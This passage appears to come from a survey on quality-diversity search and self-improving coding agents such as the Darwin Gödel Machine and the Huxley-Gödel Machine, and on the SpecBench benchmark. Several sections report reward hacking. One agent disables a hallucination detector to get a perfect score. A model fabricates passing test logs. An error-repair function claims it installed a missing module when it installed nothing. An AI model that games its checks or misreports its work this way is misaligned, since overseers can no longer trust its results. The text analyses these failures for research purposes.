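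Hill climbing would have rejected B in round 2 because it scored less than A. Here B competes only with other two-process designs, and there are none, so it survives and becomes the parent of C. In round 4, an improvement found among the larger agents returns to the first cell. Small changes to A might never have produced that improvement.

Mouret and Clune saw similar detours in practice. They used MAP-Elites to evolve neural networks that detect patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image, and sorted the networks into a grid by how modular they were and how much wiring they used. The ancestors of four randomly chosen winners had often crossed many regions of the grid. The best network MAP-Elites found also outperformed the best one from an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. These results come from a preliminary draft, and they planned to redo the experiments.

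The method has since spread to language models. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), quality-diversity methods like MAP-Elites are now a core component of systems that use language models to evolve programs, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve a varied set of training problems for a language model.

One drawback of MAP-Elites is that it needs many evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Dividing three features into ten intervals each gives 1,000 cells, and six features give a million. The number of evaluations matters little for a simulated robot, but it matters a great deal for an AI agent that has to work through a whole set of tasks in each one.

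MAP-Elites also provides only partial protection against a misleading score. In hill climbing, a design that exploits a flaw in the evaluator becomes the parent of every later design. In MAP-Elites, it takes over one cell, while the other cells keep producing designs that don't use the exploit. But its descendants can carry the exploit into other cells and take those over too. Selection also favors lucky scores. If 10,000 similar candidates are spread evenly over 100 cells, each cell holds the best of 100, but the top scorer in the whole grid is still the best of 10,000, so luck inflates its score as much as it would without the grid.

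### Who decides what counts as different

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also notes that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". In one task in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), a larger descriptor led the search to explore many combinations of energy, movement and distance from a charging station, but it explored the number of surviving robots least. A larger descriptor didn't cause this problem in another of the paper's tasks or in Lehman and Stanley's maze. The problem therefore seems to come less from the descriptor's size than from features that a design can vary without getting better at the task.

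Somebody has to choose those features, and *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that this makes the behaviour function subjective, so that exploration, diversity and the final reward all depend on the practitioner's beliefs. The objection applies to MAP-Elites too. If the grid above had sorted agents by prompt length, A and B might have shared a cell, and the search would then have kept only A. A feature can also become a target. If the feature were the number of tools an agent has, the search could fill new cells by adding useless tools.

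A common approach is to reward both novelty and performance, as *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) does for behaviour spaces that are vast or include irrelevant features. Lehman and Stanley cite a replication of the maze experiment in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the combination's solutions were more exact. However, rewarding performance brings back some of the pull towards dead ends.

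Another reply is to set a minimal criterion, a pass mark that every design must meet before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley compare this to natural evolution, where organisms live in vastly different ways but all have to reproduce. On the open map, requiring robots to finish inside the maze would serve the same purpose as the missing walls. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) goes further and drops the descriptor and the novelty archive. It evolves mazes together with the robots that navigate them, and a single run produced a broad range of both mazes and routes. A pass mark is still a measure, but it puts less pressure on designs because they gain nothing by exceeding it. However, a design can still pass by exploiting a loophole, and it then counts as much as any other that passes.

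### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A system can ask a language model what people would find interesting instead of defining novelty by a formula. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) explicitly proposes this as an answer to Goodhart's law, since an agent can satisfy a novelty formula with endless trivial variations. OMNI trains an agent on the tasks where the agent's success rate is changing fastest. It also shows a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which others are interesting. If the model judges a task boring, OMNI multiplies the agent's chance of practising it by 0.001.

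Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. With GPT-3 as the judge, the agent learned 14 of the interesting tasks. It learned 9 when it chose tasks by learning progress alone and 3 when it chose them at random. However, the boring tasks were easy to recognise as repeats because they were numerical variations, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one.

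Mathematics offers a harder test of the judge. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether a language model could identify the theorems that mathematicians single out in a large formal library, for example by naming them or listing them as main results. Given one such theorem and one that had not been singled out, an open model from 2024 ranked the right one higher 76% to 81% of the time from the statements alone. A formula combining simple features, such as the length of the proof and the range of subfields it draws on, scored 78% to 83%, and combining the formula with the model did better still. No single feature did as well as the full set. These results are respectable, but the test used theorems that already existed. A search that generates candidates and keeps those the judge likes best will also select for the judge's mistakes, as happened with the learned reward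 models.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) let such judges run the whole search. It recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking the ones they liked and building on each other's results. In one human lineage, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car. When a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) replaced the people, the archive filled with dozens of near-copies, and the model kept picking the same images. One measure of variety is how widely the meanings of model-written captions for the images are spread. On this measure, the human archive scored 0.730, the vision-language model's 0.696 and a random search 0.692. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro that produced these results.

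Earle and colleagues then tried to make the search explore more widely. Replacing a quarter of the model's choices within each session with random ones raised the score to 0.717 but made the images less sharp and refined. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.734, slightly above that of the human archive. But in the runs with many personalities, 10 to 20% of the images were uninterpretable, noisy patterns. Earle and colleagues compare these to adversarial attacks, images that cause a neural network to detect something that is not there.

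## How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a self-improving system that in theory cannot get stuck at a local optimum, because it rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, drops the proof and relies on test scores and an archive of earlier versions. This makes it practical to build and run, but it can get stuck at a local optimum or raise its test scores without getting better at coding.

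### A machine that waits for a proof

The Gödel machine's first program has two parts. One works on the task at hand, and the other searches for proofs about the program itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function, which expresses the goal as a number to maximise. The search tries out pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof that

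*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep the current program),

where *u* is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. A rewrite therefore has to be worth more than waiting for a better one, which is why Schmidhuber claims that there are "no local maxima". In the earlier coding-agent example, the machine could move from design A to the slightly worse design B if it could prove that reaching design C through B was worth the temporary loss.

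The guarantee covers only the utility function in the axioms. If that function omits readability, the machine can still find a valid proof for a rewrite that makes the program unreadable. The guarantee also does not ensure that the machine ever finds a rewrite. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful rewrites have no proof, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine cannot benefit from an improvement unless it can prove, with its limited time and memory, that the improvement is useful.

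It should be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time the change takes to install. It is much harder to prove that a new tool will help a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a testing tool that suits one project may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive such effects, so a strict Gödel machine built around a language model would probably never rewrite its first program.

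### One iteration, step by step

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their starting agent is a small Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model whose weights stay the same throughout. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system tests its agents on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from Python projects, or on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. One iteration goes like this:

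1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log from a task that it failed, together with the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request to a software engineer.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
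4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

For an agent with score *α* and *n* working children, the weight in step 1 is

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

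An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent scoring 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, roughly the same as the weaker agent's. Most of the search therefore builds on strong agents, but a weak one can always be chosen.

Unlike the MAP-Elites grid, this archive keeps every working agent, so nobody has to define what counts as a different kind of design. Agents get no reward for being different, so they can't gain a place through trivial differences. They cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

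In step 2, o1's input includes the hidden tests, so it could leak answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### Scores and transfer

Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% of the tasks and the best agent solved 30.7%. These results date from spring 2025 and reflect the models of that time. Among open-source agents whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, the best human-designed agent using the same model solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

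Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, later started from the same agent and reached 35.1% on Polyglot in only 30 iterations. They used a newer model to write the changes and another model to compare candidate agents before the slow benchmark tests finished.

Most of the improvements were practical. The agent became able to view part of a file and to replace a single passage instead of having to rewrite the whole file. It also began retrying when its answer was empty or changed only test files, and later it made several attempts and had a language model pick the best.

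The Polyglot run provides an estimate of how much of the best agent's gain was specific to the tasks used for selection. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the best agent solved 19, compared with 7 for the starting agent. On all 225 tasks, it solved 69, compared with 32. Assuming that each agent solved the same tasks both times, the number solved among the other 175 doubled from 25 to 50, or from 14.3% to 28.6%. The gain was 24 percentage points on the selection tasks but only about 14 on the rest, nearly all of which had played no part in the search. Luck and changes that happened to suit the selection tasks account for the difference, but the improvement on the other tasks is real.

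Zhang and colleagues also moved the best agents to other models and benchmarks:

| Best agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
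| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper interprets these results as evidence that the improvements are general. The agent from the SWE-bench run supports that view, since it scored within two points of the agent from the Polyglot run on Polyglot. The agent from the Polyglot run supports it much less. With the two Claude models, its lead on Polyglot was only about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance. Its improvements may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model that solved the tasks during that run.

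### Evidence that the archive escapes local optima

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. They were stepping stones in the sense of the previous section, and a strict hill climber would have rejected them. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, writes in its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such weaker ancestors had features that led to breakthroughs in their descendants.

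The dips are weaker evidence than they seem, because a lower score need not mean a worse agent. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, re-analysed the system's public logs and estimated that chance variation in the score difference between parent and child has a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. If a dip was small, the child may have been as good as its parent but scored lower by chance. The archive would then have kept an underrated agent, which is useful but different from crossing a real valley in performance. The search might also have found an equally good agent by another route.

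Ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, give a better idea of how much the archive helps. The Polyglot scores here are from the 50-task subset:

| Version | Which agent it modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the highest-scoring | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest that works | 23.0% | 14.0% |
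| Fixed editor | Any in the archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive hardly improved. It always builds on the latest working agent, even when that agent is worse than its parent, so it cannot undo a bad change. This makes it closer to a random walk than to hill climbing, and its result doesn't show how well the system would do if it always kept the best agent so far.

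The greedy version, which appears only in an appendix, always branches from the current best agent. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so at most a third of the gain seems to depend on branching from other agents.

Even that third is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report only one score per benchmark for the greedy version. When Rong He simulated the full system on SWE-bench, 90% of the runs ended with a best score between 37% and 65%, a range that includes the greedy version's 39.7%. A greedy search can also stall without a local optimum. If an agent gets a lucky score, the search keeps modifying that agent until a child beats the inflated score. The full system gradually moves on, because each working child lowers its parent's chance of being selected again.

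In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the no-archive ablation on a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, with five runs per version and held-out test tasks. The agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. With the archive, the median scores were 0.710 for paper review and 0.372 for robotics, compared with 0.0 and 0.116 without it.

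These differences are statistically significant, but each new agent again replaced its predecessor regardless of score, so this experiment doesn't test keeping the best agent either. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and most runs without an archive were still at zero when they ended.

Another experiment in *Hyperagents* kept the archive but changed the rule for choosing parents. The starting agent averaged 0.030 across the two tasks. Choosing parents at random raised this to 0.428, letting the agents write their own rule to 0.491, and using the handcrafted rule to 0.532. The differences between the three rules were not significant, so having earlier versions to return to may matter more than the rule for choosing among them. Improvement still levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed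 tasks and scoring may be responsible, in which case a larger archive would not help.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also used it to correct a fault in its own behaviour. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes fabricated its use of a tool. Instead of running a project's tests, it wrote a realistic log showing that they had all passed. Sakana AI explains that the false log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed.

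Zhang and colleagues replaced the coding score with one for genuine tool use, measured on three SWE-bench tasks. Whenever a tool actually ran, the software added markers to the log. If the model's own text contained these markers, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent earned up to one point for a log without imitations. After earning the full point, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, for a maximum of 2.0. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the detection code, because agents had gamed the score more often when they could see that code.

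Two agents stood out over 150 iterations. One scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting output from tools that had never run. The other agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by disabling the detector. It stopped recording the information the detector relied on, so the fault remained but went undetected.

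A real solution would also have earned a perfect score, so the researchers could not detect the problem from the score alone. They noticed it by reviewing the code changes, which the archive stores along with each agent's ancestry. The archive also helps with recovery because it still contains the agent that scored 1.67, which can be developed further. But someone has to read the changes, which is much harder with two thousand edits than with two.

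This is a clear case of reward hacking, but the agent may have broken the detector by accident. It could not see how the detector worked, and a comment in the changed code describes the edit as a move to a more structured log format. Selection would favour an accidental break as strongly as a deliberate one, so hiding the evaluator from the agent offers only partial protection.

### Coding skill and the skill of self-improvement

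Zhang and colleagues hope the search will find agents that are better at improving themselves as well as at coding. They assume that a higher coding score means a better ability to self-improve, since changing one's own code is a coding task. If so, each improvement should make the next one easier.

The fixed-editor version in the table gives this some support. When the starting agent made every edit, the best agents scored 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot, well below the full system. On SWE-bench, 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

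However, a benchmark task specifies what to fix, whereas self-improvement also requires deciding what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 makes that decision from a fixed prompt. The loop cannot improve this step, which involves much of the system's judgement.

The assumption has even less support outside coding. *Hyperagents* gives the example of poetry, where an agent could improve without getting better at editing its own code. In its original form, the Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0.0 on both paper review and robotics. After people rewrote its diagnosis prompt for these tasks, it scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robotics.

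A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. This lets the hyperagent change how it selects what to improve. Its scores of 0.710 and 0.372 were higher than the customised Darwin Gödel Machine's, but not significantly. On the full Polyglot benchmark, its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's.

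Some hyperagents developed their own safeguards. In one run, a version accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The hyperagent added a check for lopsided predictions, and after a correction its accuracy rose to 63%.

*Hyperagents* also measures skill at improving agents separately from skill at the task itself. Zhang and colleagues froze a meta agent, had it produce new task agents over 50 iterations, and recorded how much the best one improved on the starting agent. The task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, was new to all the meta agents. The median gain was 0.0 for meta agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.630 for those from hyperagent runs. Moving only the hyperagents' meta agents to the new task gave 0.620, while moving only their task agents gave 0.100.

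This is good evidence that one of the two skills can improve without the other. The size of the gain is less impressive, because the initial task agent again scored zero for using the wrong answer format, and a meta agent that had learned to fix such problems would start with a large advantage. When hyperagents had 200 iterations and could keep changing their meta agents, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant.

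Even in coding, the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine show little sign that its edits got better. Rong He examined 145 edits that each followed a diagnosis of a particular failed task. The edits fixed the diagnosed task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The prompt asked for general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every task would show no advantage on the diagnosed one. But if the edits had given the diagnosed task an advantage of eight percentage points, the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting it.

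On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In a simulation where edits did as much harm as good on average, selection alone produced a median best score of 51%, close to the real system's 50%. The simulation's settings came from the real system's runs, so it shows only that selection could explain the rise. It doesn't rule out that the agents also became better at improving themselves.

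Better agents did not make measurably better edits either, although more of their edits produced a working agent. An agent's score helps predict its children's scores, because they inherit most of its code, but it is a poor guide to how much the children will improve on their parent. Fu and colleagues note that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also considers how an agent's descendants perform.

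## How the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that good coders will have good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch, where metaproductivity is an agent's capacity to produce better agents. Their system, first released in October 2025, judges an agent by the results of all its descendants.

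### A proxy metric inside the search

This is a Goodhart problem even if the benchmark measures coding perfectly. The true objective in choosing a parent is the quality of the best agent that will eventually descend from it, and the parent's own score is only a proxy for that. Wang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 between the two in two earlier systems. With a correlation of 0.3, an agent that scores two standard deviations above average would typically have a lineage only 0.6 standard deviations better than the average lineage.

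The mismatch can also trap the search at a local optimum, because a low-scoring agent that could lead to better ones gets few children or none. *Beyond the Node* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that design optimisation algorithms. The problem is worse when tests are slow or need a lot of compute, because few can be run, and a score based on two or three results is mostly noise.

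### Scoring a family instead of an agent

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, as with the mammals. Wang and colleagues took the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity, in its simplest form, as

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)],

where *a*′ ranges over the agents in *a*'s clade when the search ends, and *U* is an agent's true average pass rate on the benchmark. The expectation E covers all the ways the search might continue, so the value depends on the search's rules and its remaining budget. Nobody can calculate it while the search is running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses an estimate:

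estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed in *a*'s clade / tests taken in *a*'s clade.

Suppose a starting agent has two children, B and C. B has two children of its own, while C has a child and a grandchild:

| Agent | Parent | Own results | Own score | Clade results | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Starting agent | 14 of 20 | 70% | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| B1 | B | 9 of 20 | 45% | 9 of 20 | 45% |
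| B2 | B | 7 of 20 | 35% | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| C | Starting agent | 10 of 20 | 50% | 49 of 80 | 61% |
| C1 | C | 13 of 20 | 65% | 39 of 60 | 65% |
| C2 | C1 | 26 of 40 | 65% | 26 of 40 | 65% |

B has the highest score, so a greedy search would modify it again, even though both its children turned out much worse. The clade score favours C's line, where the agents have improved.

The definition uses the best agent in the clade, but the estimate is an average. To bring the two closer, the system tests promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average, as with C2's 40 tests. A distant descendant counts as much as a child. Lai and colleagues use a similar score but give less credit for more distant descendants.

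A clade score is informative only once an agent has descendants. The clade score of the planner-and-worker agent from the earlier example, which scored 38 itself, would rise after it had a child that scored 60, but it would not help the agent get that first child.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that a search with access to the true CMP could act exactly as a Gödel machine would in a simplified setting. In this setting, the machine has one parent, creates a child, and must keep one of the two. The theorem also assumes that:

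- only the final agent's performance matters;
- tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before;
- the machine knows the utility function, and its proofs use none of the budget;
- the budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs one unit.

In the proof, once the machine has chosen between parent and child, every later agent descends from the one it kept. Each agent's CMP is therefore the expected final result of keeping it, so picking the agent with the higher CMP is optimal.

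The theorem assumes that the true CMP is known, which is the hardest part because it requires knowing how future modifications will turn out. It gives no guarantee about the estimate of CMP. Like the original Gödel machine's guarantee, the theorem covers only the utility function, which here is the benchmark pass rate.

### Thompson sampling

The Huxley-Gödel Machine does not simply modify the agent with the highest clade score, because a low score may be bad luck. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

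Beta(*τ*(1 + *s*), *τ*(1 + *f*)),

where *s* and *f* are the numbers of passed and failed tests in the clade. It then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is centred near the clade's pass rate and narrows as results accumulate, so an agent with few results has a better chance of an unusually high draw.

*τ* is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows as the search goes on, making the draws less random. If B and C were the only candidates, C would win about nine draws in ten at the start and almost every draw once only a tenth of the budget was left. If the draws used only the agents' own results, B would win about nine in ten at the start.

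Darzi, Balija and He (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that this method treats all untested agents alike. Until its clade has results, an agent's draw averages one half, regardless of the edit that created it.

### Testing one task at a time

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it exists. An agent that fails nine tasks in a row can continue to use up tests while a more promising older agent waits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates expansion, which means creating a new agent, from evaluation. It expands whenever

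*N*^0.6 ≥ number of agents,

where *N* is the number of tests so far. Otherwise it gives one agent one more task, choosing the agent by Thompson sampling on its own results. The rule allows about 15 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, or roughly 15 tests per agent by then. Many processors can work at once, each starting a new job as soon as it finishes the last.

The drawback is that agents face different tasks. Fu and colleagues observed that some agents got high scores because they happened to receive easier tasks, and their own system gives every agent the same subset of tasks. Wang and colleagues noticed a related bias in which an agent's first results look too good because easy tasks tend to finish sooner. Many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did much worse. It took 50 tests for the bias to almost disappear, far more than the average agent gets in an 800-test search.

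### A cautious choice of the final agent

The agent with the highest score may have been lucky on a few tests, so the system chooses which agent to return by comparing a low percentile of their plausible pass rates, apparently the first percentile in the experiments. An agent that passed 9 of 10 tests has a score of 90% and a first percentile of about 53%. One that passed 45 of 60 ranks higher because its first percentile is about 60%, even though its score is only 75%.

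This guards against scores based on too few tests, but when all agents have taken the same number of tests, it gives the same ranking as the raw score. Fu and colleagues ran into this with their own system on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their starting agent passed 14 of 50 tasks, and the search's top scorer passed 19. When they ran both three times on the full benchmark, the top scorer averaged 28.1% and the starting agent 29.2%. Another agent, which had passed 18 tasks and which a language model judged best from its code, averaged 36.7%.

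### How well clade scores predict

Wang and colleagues compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best agent so far. They used Polyglot and 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked. After each search, they correlated the system's guide for choosing parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. The weighted figures give more weight to agents with more test results behind the prediction:

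| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade score (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Each agent's clade score was calculated without the agent's own tests or the whole branch that contained its best descendant, so that no result was used to predict itself. The score still had the highest correlation in every column, although its lead in unweighted correlation on SWE-bench was small.

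These correlations probably overstate how much the clade score helps during a search. They come from finished family trees, so the predictions use relatives that did not exist when the system made many of its choices. An agent with only one child has no results left after the removals, so the clade-score figures can cover only agents with at least two children. Each guide was also tested on the tree its own system grew, which makes the rows less comparable.

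### Accuracy, cost and transfer

Each system had a budget of 800 tests and began with the same agent:

| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine had the best accuracy on the SWE-bench subset, 56.67%, but that is 34 tasks out of 60, only two more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32, and the difference could easily be chance. The 2.38-fold reduction in CPU-hours is more impressive, but much of it may come from running jobs in parallel. The systems differ in several ways, so these results don't show how much the clade scores contributed.

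Darzi and colleagues ran a somewhat better test, with twelve runs per method and scores on held-out tasks. On Polyglot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing parents by clade reached 64.0%, and favouring edits to high-scoring parents reached 60.4%. The standard deviation between runs was about 4 points. Clade selection also scored higher in the other three comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. However, the method that favoured high-scoring parents used most of its tests on preparation and created only 24 agents in the Polyglot search, compared with 144 for clade selection. A third method, which also considered the text of each edit, averaged slightly higher than clade selection in all four comparisons. The text of an edit therefore seems to contain some useful information before the edited agent has any descendants.

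For a larger run, Wang and colleagues ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, which includes 207 tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. With the same model, it solved 83 of these, compared with 72 for its original ancestor and 82 for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent. Its gain over its ancestor on these unseen tasks was 5.3 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 8.2-point gain on the tasks that guided the search. With GPT-5, the agent solved 101 of the unseen tasks without further changes.

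Transfer to less similar tasks was weaker in a later replication. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its score on a 60-task Polyglot subset rose from 50.8% to 77.9%. The resulting agent went from 41.7% to 43.3% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench and fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The fall may be due to chance, but hardly any of the 27-point gain carried over. An agent from a separate run on SWE-bench Verified did keep an advantage on the same tasks when used with two DeepSeek models, with gains of 10 and 25 points. In these experiments, the improvements therefore transferred better to other models than to other benchmarks.

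### The benchmark stays the same

Clade scores pool more results, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove errors that related agents share, and every result still comes from the same benchmark. If descendants inherit an exploit, as they can in MAP-Elites, the tests they pass with it raise the clade scores of all their ancestors, and the search creates more agents like them.

SWE-bench Verified has errors of this kind. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked project maintainers to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would not have merged roughly half. The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the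 tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could also recall the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks, so a pass may partly reflect memory.

One of the self-modifications that Wang and colleagues reproduce adds a function that is supposed to diagnose and repair errors. When a Python module is missing, the function writes a message that it "would attempt to install" the module, installs nothing, and reports the error as resolved. A reviewer would probably reject this code, but it does not lower the agent's pass rate on the benchmark as long as the agent solves the same tasks. A better way of choosing parents cannot correct this, so Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, kept the clade scores but let the evaluator change along with the agents.

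## SpecBench and code that passes its tests but fails as a whole

A SWE-bench task usually asks for a small change to a program that people have already designed, so most of its parts already fit together. An agent that writes a large program from scratch has to make the parts fit together itself, and it may produce more code than any developer can review. Developers then depend on automated tests, many of which check one feature at a time. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the results of such tests can overstate the quality of the finished program.

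### Tests of features and tests of combinations

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version. The largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task comes with a written specification, some starter code and two sets of tests. The visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, check single features. The hidden tests combine those features as a user of the finished program would. The gap is

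Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

In one task the agent builds a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The visible tests cover the main commands separately: SELECT picks columns, JOIN links two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. One program had a separate piece of code for each command and passed every visible test. A hidden test then joined a table of employees to a table of departments, grouped the result by a department column and filtered the groups. The JOIN code worked, but the GROUP BY code could not find the department column, because that column came from the other table. The program passed 35% of the hidden tests, so

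Δ = 100% − 35% = 65 points.

The pieces needed a shared record of which columns exist and where they come from, but the program could pass every visible test without one. This task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points, so the 65-point figure is rough. It is still far more than one or two unlucky tests would produce.

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, because the specification already requires the features to work together and the reference program passes both sets of tests. A small gap doesn't always mean that the code works, since a compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets and has a gap of zero.

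### Program size and model strength

All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished strong models from weak ones. The weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a crude measure of coding ability. Even the strongest models, from early 2026, scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

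The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or 28 according to the paper's abstract. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

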